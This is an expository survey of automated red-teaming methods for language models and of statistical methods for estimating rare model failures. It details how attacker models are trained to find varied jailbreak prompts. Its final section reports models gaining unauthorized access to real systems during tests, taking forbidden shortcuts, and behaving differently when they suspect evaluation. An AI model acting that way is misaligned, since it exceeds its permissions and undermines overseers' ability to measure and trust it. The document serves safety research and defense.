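Red-teaming a language model means searching for prompts that make it give harmful replies, so that its developer can train it to refuse them before release. Doing this by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers also train a second language model to write the prompts. The prompts have to be varied, because a model that has learned to refuse only one attack remains vulnerable to others.

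### How an attacker model learns

During training, the attacker writes a prompt, the tested model replies, and a classifier estimates the probability that the reply is harmful. This probability is the attacker's reward. Researchers often average it over several replies, because the tested model may answer the same prompt differently. A KL penalty for departing from a pretrained language model discourages the attacker from writing gibberish.

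Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give two reasons why this training leads to repetition. Once the attacker has found a few prompts that work, reinforcement learning makes them more and more likely, and neither the reward nor the KL penalty favors a new prompt over one the attacker has already written. In the red-teaming study by Lee and colleagues, an attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, ended up writing almost the same prompt every time.

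The narrowing can also be gradual. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller model that was learning to refuse its attacks. The reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of attacks with the same harmful goal. Over 24 updates, this distance fell to 61–63% of its starting value in all three runs, while the median success rate during training rose from 4% to 40%.

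A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the source of the narrowing. From the first update onward, successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks. Attacks resembling an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those resembling an earlier failure.

These findings suggest that part of the narrowing comes from the target distribution itself. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a beta of 0.005, the tilted distribution is almost the same as the base distribution restricted to successful prompts, which are less varied than the base distribution as a whole. Tava's measure also compares the trained attacker with an untrained one whose attacks mostly failed. The average distance may therefore fall both because the attacker has stopped writing prompts that fail and because it has lost some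 ways of succeeding.

### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues add an entropy bonus and two novelty bonuses to the attacker's reward. If s(x) is the attacker's probability of writing prompt x, and p(x) is the pretrained model's, the attacker maximizes the average of

toxicity − beta · ln [s(x)/p(x)] − eta · ln s(x) + λ₁ · B₁(x) + λ₂ · B₂(x)

The bonus B₁ falls as the prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts, and the bonus B₂ falls as the prompt's embedding becomes more similar to theirs. The bonuses have weights λ₁ and λ₂, respectively.

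If the list of earlier prompts stayed fixed, the bonuses would just be part of the reward, and the optimum would be a tilted distribution with a flattened base. But the list grows throughout training, so the optimum keeps changing. The useful product is therefore all the prompts written during training, which Hong and colleagues evaluate, rather than the final attacker.

The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. When the task was to continue a text, it succeeded about as often as an ordinary reinforcement learning attacker and wrote more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it succeeded more often and its prompts were again more varied. Increasing the KL penalty instead of adding novelty bonuses made prompts more varied but less successful, and raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 still produced less variety than the bonuses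 did.

The weights need tuning, and a bad setting can make the search fail. When Lee and colleagues ran this method against Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat, two models with safety training, it found no successful prompts. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity with a different diversity term. In one setup the term improved success on types of attack outside the training set, but in another it made training collapse.

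Attackers can also earn a novelty bonus by rewording a few strategies instead of finding new ones, as *PIPETTE* (2026) found for attacks that plant text in the data AI agents read. The attackers' coverage of a separate set of attacks stopped improving during training.

### Filling a grid of attack types

Quality-diversity search is a family of methods that look for the best example of each of many types. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, apply it to attack prompts with a grid of 100 cells. Each cell combines one of ten kinds of harm, such as fraud, with one of ten styles of attack, such as role play. The method doesn't train an attacker. It repeats these steps:

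1. Pick a prompt from the grid, and pick a different cell to fill, favoring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell, and discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Give the new prompt to the tested model.
4. Have a judge model compare the reply with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and keep the prompt with the more harmful reply.

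The search maximizes within each cell but gives every cell an equal share of the final collection. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B.

The grid guarantees only that the prompts have different labels. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity check in step 2, the success rate rose to 99%, but many cells held nearly identical prompts. A score for overlapping word sequences, where 1 means complete overlap, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The researchers also have to choose the harms and styles in advance, so nothing in the search rewards finding a kind of attack that nobody listed.

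### GFlowNet search followed by imitation

Lee and colleagues were the first to generate attack prompts by distribution matching. They train the attacker with the trajectory-balance loss, partly on off-policy samples. The reward combines toxicity with fluency, measured as the prompt's probability under a pretrained model.

This was not enough against models with safety training, where successful prompts are rare and the reward gives little guidance. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They collected every first-stage prompt that passed thresholds for both toxicity and fluency. They then went back to the original pretrained model and trained it on this collection by maximum likelihood, which means making the collected prompts as probable as possible.

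They trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, then tried 1,024 prompts from each on that model and ten others. The table shows success rates averaged over five runs. Few-shot prompting means showing a language model five example attacks and asking it for another, with no training.

| Method | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 18.31% | 8.13% | 20.34% | 25.48% |
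| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0% | 0% | 90.81% |
| PPO with novelty bonuses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet only | 11.57% | 5.15% | 13.21% | 43.64% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.16% | 27.39% | 52.01% | 66.63% |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate against the model it was trained to attack, but its prompts worked on only one of the ten other models, Mistral. The two-stage method succeeded between 23% and 77% of the time on each of those ten. Without the imitation stage, the GFlowNet did worse than few-shot prompting on Gemma-2b-it, so the method needed both stages.

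The method that did best overall uses reward-proportional training to search for prompts, then imitates those above the thresholds, giving one that barely passed the same weight as the most toxic. The final attacker therefore doesn't sample in proportion to reward. How often it writes each kind of prompt depends on what the search found and where the researchers set the thresholds.

The imitation stage still depended on the search stage. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the search collected 9,021 prompts that passed the thresholds, whereas PPO with novelty bonuses collected none and so left the second stage nothing to imitate. Imitation took only about two hours, after nearly 42 hours of search. It also made the results less sensitive to the temperature beta; tuning beta alone forced a sharp trade-off between success and variety. To attack a new model, a developer can score the stored prompts against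 it and repeat only the second stage.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether varied attacks make better training data. They fine-tuned six copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse attacks, each on 1,024 prompts from a different method, and tested each copy against prompts from all six. The copy trained on the two-stage prompts resisted the other reinforcement learning attacks best, and none of the other copies withstood the two-stage attacks. Some of the comparisons were against weak baselines, however, because the REINFORCE copy had seen almost the same prompt 1,024 times and the prompts written with novelty bonuses had not worked as attacks.

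### Changing the tested model during the search

Even the two-stage method tends to favor attacks that are easy to find. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that the method's prompts could cluster in a few categories of harm, such as privacy violations. To avoid this, they periodically pause the search and train the tested model to refuse all the attacks found so far. Those prompts then earn little reward, so the next target distribution puts its mass on other prompts. The attacker restarts each round from its pretrained state with an empty store of prompts. After the last round, they train a final attacker to imitate the prompts collected across all rounds.

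Yun and colleagues compared the original and revised methods by having each attack a model trained on the other's prompts. The revised attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against the model trained on the original's prompts, while the original attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against the model trained on the revised one's. The extra training added about 6% to the running time, and variety stopped increasing after five rounds. The prompts also helped protect larger models. Llama-3.3-70B resisted 99.28% of attacks from the tested methods after fine-tuning on prompts found by attacking a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 70.51% after training on ordinary GFlowNet prompts.

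Tava's follow-up provides some independent support for changing the tested model to keep attacks varied. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 89% of its original variety when the tested model was learning to refuse, but only 50% when the tested model stayed fixed. Training the tested model to refuse delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it. Unlike Yun and colleagues, Tava didn't restart the attacker between updates, and each figure comes from a single run.

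A related idea is to keep the tested model fixed and change where the sampler searches. In *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) train a second sampler, the teacher, to find outputs on which the first has a high trajectory-balance loss. The loss counts 20 times as much when the first sampler generates an output too rarely as when it generates it too often. The teacher improved coverage in synthetic and biochemical tasks, but Kim and colleagues did not design it specifically for attack prompts.

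### Noisy rewards and Stable-GFlowNet

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek et al., 2026) attributes much of the remaining loss of variety to two problems in training. The learned estimate of the normalizing constant Z is hard to get right over all possible prompts. The reward is also noisy, because the tested model's replies vary and the classifier gives even gibberish a toxicity score of about 0.2 to 0.3.

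To avoid estimating Z, they compare prompts in pairs:

L(x₁, x₂) = (ln [s(x₁)/s(x₂)] − ln [R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

If one prompt has a reward of 0.8 and another 0.2, the loss is zero when the attacker writes the first four times as often as the second. Z cancels because it would appear in both probabilities. Averaged over pairs of the attacker's own samples, the loss is twice the variance of ln s(x) − ln R(x). The variance is zero only if s(x) is proportional to R(x), so the optimum is unchanged.

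Each comparison now contains the noise from two rewards, so Kwon and colleagues ignore pairs whose rewards differ by less than a set factor, about 1.65 in their main experiments. Noise alone could produce such a small difference. Two prompts with equal rewards still end up equally likely if training compares both with a third prompt whose reward is clearly higher or lower.

They also changed how the reward controls fluency. They penalize a prompt if the average log-probability of its seven least likely tokens is below a threshold, instead of multiplying the reward by the prompt's base probability. The next table shows the number of distinct successful attacks among 1,024 prompts under each form of control.

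| Fluency control | Loss with a learned Z | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reward multiplied by base probability | 14 | 20 |
| Threshold on the whole prompt's log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Threshold on the seven least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

The change in fluency control made the largest difference, and an example from Lee and colleagues suggests why. Two grammatical prompts are almost equally toxic, but one is longer and uses less common words. The longer prompt's lower base probability makes its total reward more than 10^24 times smaller, so a perfect proportional sampler would almost never generate it. With a fluency threshold, both prompts can count fully. The imitation stage in the earlier method also uses a fluency threshold, which may be one reason it helped so much.

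Removing the learned Z also helped, and this could be done without pairwise comparison. Replacing ln Z with a batch average gave 106 distinct attacks, and a batch median gave 110. Pairwise comparison has the advantage of allowing the noise filter, which raised the count from 108 to 121.

In the main comparison, Stable-GFlowNet found an average of 134 distinct attacks and an ordinary GFlowNet found about 18. Their success rates were 92.6% and 93.8%. When each method attacked a model trained on the other's prompts, Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.5% of the time and the ordinary GFlowNet 0.03%. Kwon and colleagues don't mention giving the ordinary GFlowNet an imitation stage, so these results don't show how Stable-GFlowNet compares with the full method of Lee and colleagues.

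### What the diversity measures count

How varied a set of attacks appears depends heavily on how variety is measured. Kwon and colleagues compared several methods of attacking Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, including Jailbreak-R1, an existing 8-billion-parameter attacker that they used without retraining. They generated 1,024 prompts with each method.

| Method | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks | Embedding diversity | Categories of harm |
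|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 2.5% | 21 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 0.80 | 7 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 0.33 | 4 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 0.48 | 7 |

Few-shot prompting produces attacks with more diverse embeddings than Stable-GFlowNet does, but they cover fewer than half as many categories of harm. *CoFiBreak* (2026) points out that embedding diversity can mislead because the distance between two attacks depends partly on their goals. An attacker that uses one trick for many goals can therefore look varied. Tava avoids this by comparing only attacks with the same goal.

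Yun and colleagues propose measuring categorical distance instead, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different categories of harm. This shows when an attacker has settled on one topic, but it doesn't measure differences in method, and it depends on the classifier's list of categories. Kwon and colleagues, for example, found that their classifier tended to label attacks involving sexual crimes as violent crimes.

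Counting distinct attacks has its own bias, because a method that rarely succeeds has few attacks to count. All of Jailbreak-R1's roughly 75 successes were distinct, while Stable-GFlowNet's 134 distinct attacks came from about 948 successes. If Jailbreak-R1 kept producing new attacks at the same rate, it would pass 134 after about 1,800 prompts. The count also depends on how researchers group the prompts. In one run, one algorithm sorted Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes into 78 groups, and another sorted them into 8.

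Success on other models is a more practical test, but it also depends on which models the researchers choose. REINFORCE's single prompt would look highly transferable if tested only on Mistral. Samvelyan and colleagues found that 82% of the prompts developed against Llama 3-Instruct 8B worked on Mistral 7B, but only 10% of those developed against Mistral worked on Llama. Prompts generally transferred better from safer models to less safe ones.

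*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen et al., 2026) applied the two-stage method in English and Turkish. The English attacks remained effective on a larger version of the tested model, but the Turkish ones were much less successful. Ozcam and colleagues think this is because the Turkish prompts were less varied, but the larger model may instead resist Turkish attacks better.

Repeating the search after the developer has tried to fix the problem is a more demanding test. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on prompts from 12 grids, then tried 300 prompts from three others. The success rate of those 300 prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid worked. The 300 prompts came from a search against the old model, so testing with them missed weaknesses that a new search could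 find.

### Classifier errors and the fluency prior

An attacker finds whatever the classifier scores as harmful, including replies it scores by mistake. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts for which their classifier rated Llama-2-7b-chat's replies as toxic. The examples they print are polite but odd. In one, which scored 51% for toxicity, the model wrongly denies that college football is a real activity, but few people would call that toxic. Lee and colleagues had no successes when they tried the same method on this model, perhaps partly because they used a different classifier.

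Matching a distribution can make these false modes worse. Suppose the target is proportional to toxicity, and gibberish scores 0.25. A real attack with a score of 1 is only four times as likely as any one string of gibberish, and gibberish strings vastly outnumber real attacks. Even a perfect sampler would produce almost only gibberish, which fits the zeros in Kwon and colleagues' table for training without fluency control.

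Success rates can also change greatly with the classifier. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for a benchmark of harmful requests and counted 8 successes with the benchmark's own classifier but 66 with another, Llama Guard. In their cybersecurity tests, an automatic judge counted every prompt as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the model. On a sample of 100 replies, human raters agreed with each other 83% of the time, about as often as they agreed with GPT-4.

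The fluency factor can also steer generation away from prompts that attackers would use. Lee and colleagues want natural prompts because a simple filter can block strange ones, which is a good reason to screen out gibberish. But a pretrained model's probabilities reflect its training text, which differs from what people type into a chatbot, and attackers can use any wording that works. For example, misspelling is one of the attack styles in the Rainbow Teaming grid, and a fluency factor makes misspelled prompts less likely.

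The mix of prompts that an attacker writes therefore does not predict how common each kind of failure will be in use. If 30% of its successful prompts concern privacy, privacy violations could still make up 1% or 80% of the harmful replies that real users receive. To estimate that share, a developer also needs to know how often real users send each kind of prompt.

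## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A developer can estimate the rate of a common failure by running the system on a representative sample of user prompts and counting the failures. This method does not work for rare failures, which still matter at scale. A chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day would produce a one-in-100-million failure about ten times a day.

### Where plain sampling stops working

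As before, p(x) is the base probability of an input x, f(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise, and μ = Σ p(x) f(x) is the failure rate. Plain sampling estimates μ as the share of failures among n inputs drawn from p. This estimate equals μ on average, but for small μ its standard error is about μ/√(nμ), which is larger than μ when μ is below 1/n. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − μ)^n, or about e^(−nμ).

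| True rate | Chance of no failures in 65,536 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of one failure | Runs for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | Almost 0 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^-5 | 52% | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 10^-8 | 99.93% | 300 million | 10 billion |

When a failure's rate is well below 1/n, a developer who tests the model n times will nearly always see no failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the developer then can't tell a rate of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. After n runs without a failure, though, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

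Measuring how often a failure occurs also takes many more runs than finding one example, about 33 times as many in the table. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which studies models that reproduce their training texts almost word for word, reports that a reliable estimate takes orders of magnitude more runs than a single example does.

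### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a proposal distribution g, under which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by g(x):

μ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ g(x) · [p(x)/g(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over draws from the proposal g, in which each failure counts as its weight, p(x)/g(x), and each success counts as zero. A failure that is a thousand times as likely under g as under p therefore counts as a thousandth. The identity holds as long as g gives some probability to every failing input.

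The best proposal is the one whose weighted draws vary least. The variance of a single weighted draw is

Σ p(x)² f(x)/g(x) − μ²

Let h(x) = p(x) f(x)/μ, which is the failure distribution. The variance then becomes

μ² · [Σ h(x)²/g(x) − 1]

The part in brackets is the chi-squared divergence of h from g, without the factor of ½ used earlier, and it is zero only when g equals h. The failure distribution h is therefore the ideal proposal. Every draw from it has a weight of exactly μ, so a single draw would be enough. Nobody can use it directly, because calculating the weight requires knowing μ, but a proposal close to it needs far fewer draws than plain sampling.

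Tilting is one way to get closer. In the earlier five-output example, tilting at beta = 1 raises the probability of the flawed output E from 0.1% to 70%. If E is the only failure, plain sampling needs about 2,400 times as many draws as the tilted proposal to reach the same precision. Strong selection was dangerous when the system acted on its draws, but here the weights correct the estimate for it.

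The same method can estimate expected harm if the amount of harm replaces f(x). The ideal proposal then draws each failure in proportion to its rate times its harm.

### A missing mode gives no warning

The three failures compared earlier, A, B and C, have rates of 10^-3, 10^-5 and 10^-8, for a total of about 0.00101. Suppose a proposal samples only B but matches the failure distribution perfectly within B. Every draw is then a failure with a weight of 10^-5, so the estimate is 10^-5, about a hundred times too low. Because every draw has the same weight, the standard error is zero, and more draws would not correct the estimate.

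Giving A a tiny probability makes the estimate correct on average, but individual runs are rarely accurate. Suppose the proposal produces A once in a million draws and B the rest of the time. In 99% of runs with 10,000 draws, A never appears and the estimate is again about 10^-5. In the remaining 1%, A usually appears once with a weight of 1,000, which puts the estimate at 0.1, about a hundred times too high.

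Errors of this kind usually make the estimate too low. The weights are never negative and their average is at most the true rate, so an estimate can exceed ten times the true rate in at most one run in ten. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that failures are common, but a low estimate is weak evidence that they are rare.

One safeguard is to take a tenth of the draws from the base distribution, which caps every weight at 10. With 100,000 draws, about ten would be cases of A, and together they would add the missing 0.001 to the estimate. C would still almost certainly be absent, which hardly affects the total rate but leaves out 6.3% of the expected harm. The safeguard also works only for failures common enough to turn up in ordinary runs, so it would fail for A if A's rate were 10^-9.

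### Wu and Hilton's test on small transformers

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, set up a problem in which they could check estimates of very small probabilities. They used three language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model reads a random string of tokens, gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit, and outputs the token with the highest logit. Outputting one particular token counts as a "failure", and the task is to estimate how often this happens.

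The strings came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, Python code ending in a colon, capital letters after "He screamed" or "She screamed", and Spanish words. In each, every token is random and independent of the others. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave qualitatively the same results.

To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) strings from each distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. A token with a probability of 10^-9 appears only about four times in such a sample, so the "true" values for the rarest tokens are rough. Each estimation method could use up to 2^16 (65,536) model calls.

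Two of the four methods use importance sampling:

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** changes the probabilities at each position in the string separately. It makes a token more likely if, according to the model's gradients, the token tends to raise the target's logit. It recalculates these effects as the proposal changes.
- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** considers the whole string at once. It takes a random walk through possible strings, replacing one token at a time, and is designed to visit each string in proportion to its probability under the proposal.

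The other two use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target:

- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** records the activations just before the model computes its logits. It splits each one into a part along a direction that favors the target and a remainder, chosen so that the two are uncorrelated. It then combines every first part with every remainder and counts how many combinations would produce the target. From 65,536 real activations, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
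- **Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD)** measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest one, treats this gap as following a bell curve, and estimates how often it would close.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If μ is the true probability and m is the estimate, the loss is

μ/m − ln(μ/m) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, which did better than GLD. GLD was barely better than the stand-in for plain sampling, which gives the same well-chosen constant for every token. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models, and ITGIS can't represent them. The best method also depended on the input. For example, MHIS did better on hexadecimal strings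 and ITGIS on Spanish.

The scoring may have helped the search methods. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula that turned zeros into small positive numbers. They fitted this formula to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer facing an unknown failure would not have. The targets were also much simpler than the failures that matter in practice, which may involve long texts or a series of actions.

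### Tilted proposals and red-teaming

MHIS draws from a tilted distribution in which the target's logit takes the place of the reward:

g(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(target logit(x)/T)

The temperature T has the same role as beta. If T is too high, few draws are failures, and if it is too low, the draws concentrate on the inputs with the highest logits and may miss other failures. ITGIS uses the same formula for each token position.

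An attacker trained with a KL penalty has a target distribution of the same form. Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the developer can calculate p(x)/g(x). A trained attacker model gives a probability g(x) for every prompt it writes. The grid search in *Rainbow Teaming* doesn't give this probability, so a developer can't reweight its prompts by that ratio.

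The base probability p(x) is harder to get. If it comes from a pretrained language model, the estimate is of the failure rate on prompts that model would write, rather than on prompts users send. The estimate will be too low if the attacker's successful prompts lack variety. If the attacker has collapsed to a single successful prompt, the estimate will be roughly that prompt's base probability, even if many other prompts would also have worked.

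### When no search can find a failing input

Importance sampling depends on finding failures, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random, and SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs. No computer can find an input that produces a chosen output, so an estimate of that output's probability based on search would be zero. Treating the outputs as random gives an estimate of 2^-256, about 10^-77, without requiring an example.

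Activation extrapolation is an attempt to reason about neural networks in the same way. It could matter for a model that fails only when its input contains a secret trigger phrase that no search is likely to find. QLD is far from solving that problem, because it extrapolates from activations on ordinary inputs, which may contain no trace of a mechanism that only the trigger activates.

A good estimate could also help in training, since a developer could adjust the model to lower the estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which finds inputs that cause failures and trains the model on them. Activation extrapolation does not need such inputs, so it could offer a new way to make failures rarer. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it for this reason, despite its weaker results.

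*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports the general approach in a simpler setting, wide neural networks with random weights. Its method estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs, and is much more efficient than sampling. However, a trained language model has structure that such a calculation could miss.

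### Later estimation methods

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) return to Wu and Hilton's problem and break a rare event into several more common ones. If each of eight stages has a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before, the final event has a probability of 10^-8, but each one-in-ten chance is easy to measure.

Their method, GA-AMLS, starts with a set of activations and scores how close each one is to producing the target. At each stage it discards those below a threshold, copies the survivors and moves the copies slightly, using gradients to keep them similar to typical activations. The final estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each stage. DiFS, the diffusion method described earlier, also moves its threshold toward failure in steps, but GA-AMLS works on activations instead of inputs.

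When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS was more accurate than the strongest earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu attribute this tendency to QLD's assumption that its two parts are independent, when they are only uncorrelated. They also report that importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest targets and returns an estimate of zero, a failure that the fitted adjustment in the original comparison would have hidden.

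They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the developer choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. For a catastrophic failure, a developer may prefer a method that errs on the high side. If false alarms use up a limited budget for investigation, GA-AMLS may be the better choice. But GA-AMLS advances through near misses, so at an early stage it could lose a failure that gives no sign of being close until it happens.

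Other researchers estimate how often a model's random replies to a given prompt are harmful, rather than how often random inputs cause a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares importance sampling with 1,000 replies per prompt to plain sampling with 10,000. The two estimates agreed for most prompts in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, but a plain sample of 10,000 is too small to check estimates of rates much below one in 10,000.

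Dorman and colleagues (2026) use several tilted distributions instead of one. They give each text a numerical score, divide the scores into ranges, draw texts from distributions tilted toward different scores, and reweight the texts to estimate the probability of each range. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) adds a model that predicts from a partial text whether the finished text's score will fall in a given range. This model must be trained on separate samples from those used for the estimate, because reusing samples can bias the result.

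### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from near misses to predict failures that don't appear in a small test. The paper measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behavior. Even if every reply in a test was safe, the test can still show that some queries came closer to a failure than others.

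Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. This is a rough forecast of the riskiest query among n. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, shows that the tails of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume a shape called the Gumbel distribution for the quantity −ln(−ln of the elicitation probability). Their assumption leads to a simple rule for large n:

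−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

The constants C and k come from a straight line fitted to the ten highest scores in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. The logarithm of the probability halves with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is 10^-2 for one query in 10,000 and 10^-1 for one in 100,000. Based on a test of 1,000 queries that probably produced no failures, the forecast would be that the riskiest of 100,000 queries fails one time in ten.

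In the main experiments, an AI model wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The elicitation probability was usually the chance of one specific harmful reply. Jones and colleagues could calculate this from the tested model's token probabilities, so they measured very small values without sampling many replies. They compared their forecasts with a simpler method's, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

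| What the method forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

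An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, so a minority of much larger errors must have raised the average. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86% when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. The extreme-value method is safer than the bell curve because it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

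The last row of the table concerns system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular application. The tested model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Its answers may not show how it would act in a real task.

A smaller test used whole replies instead of one fixed text. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half of the time. This test needed 100 to 500 replies per query, so it took much more compute.

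The method assumes that the ten highest scores show the shape of the tail. This assumption fails if rarer queries trigger a different kind of failure. If one query in 50,000 does this, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none of them, and the other scores can't reveal the problem. The forecast then has the same fault as a proposal that misses a mode. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but deployment can involve billions of queries. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so their forecasts don't cover attackers who change their prompts in response to the model.

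### When tests differ from deployment

A failure rate always depends on the distribution of inputs it is measured on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the choice of distribution can matter. It describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. An early scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which internet access seemed possible found three of them, or about two per 100,000. A later scan of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found all four and no other case as serious, or about one per 120 million.

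The first rate is about 2,500 times the second, and neither predicts the rate in ordinary use. All four cases came from one outside partner's tests, in which a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. If a developer knows how deployment inputs differ from test inputs, importance weights can correct for the difference, except in situations that the test never included.

They also can't help if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026),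 a news report on the findings from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, says that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of runs in one evaluation.

A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently as a result. But suppose a model never fails when it suspects a test and fails 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, its measured failure rate is 0.04%. If it never suspects a test in deployment, its failure rate there is 1%, which is 25 times as high. More test runs would make the 0.04% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 1%.

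Evidence is mixed on whether models misbehave less when told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these results tentative.

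Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. This effect may partly explain the Fable result, because the added sentence mentioned agent behavior as well as a benchmark. A developer therefore can't assume that test results are always too optimistic, or correct them all by the same factor.

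Anthropic's audit looked for test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity, and in 43% of transcripts the auditors' tools linked this awareness to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the published results give little idea of how those choices changed, or whether they made the model look safer or less safe.

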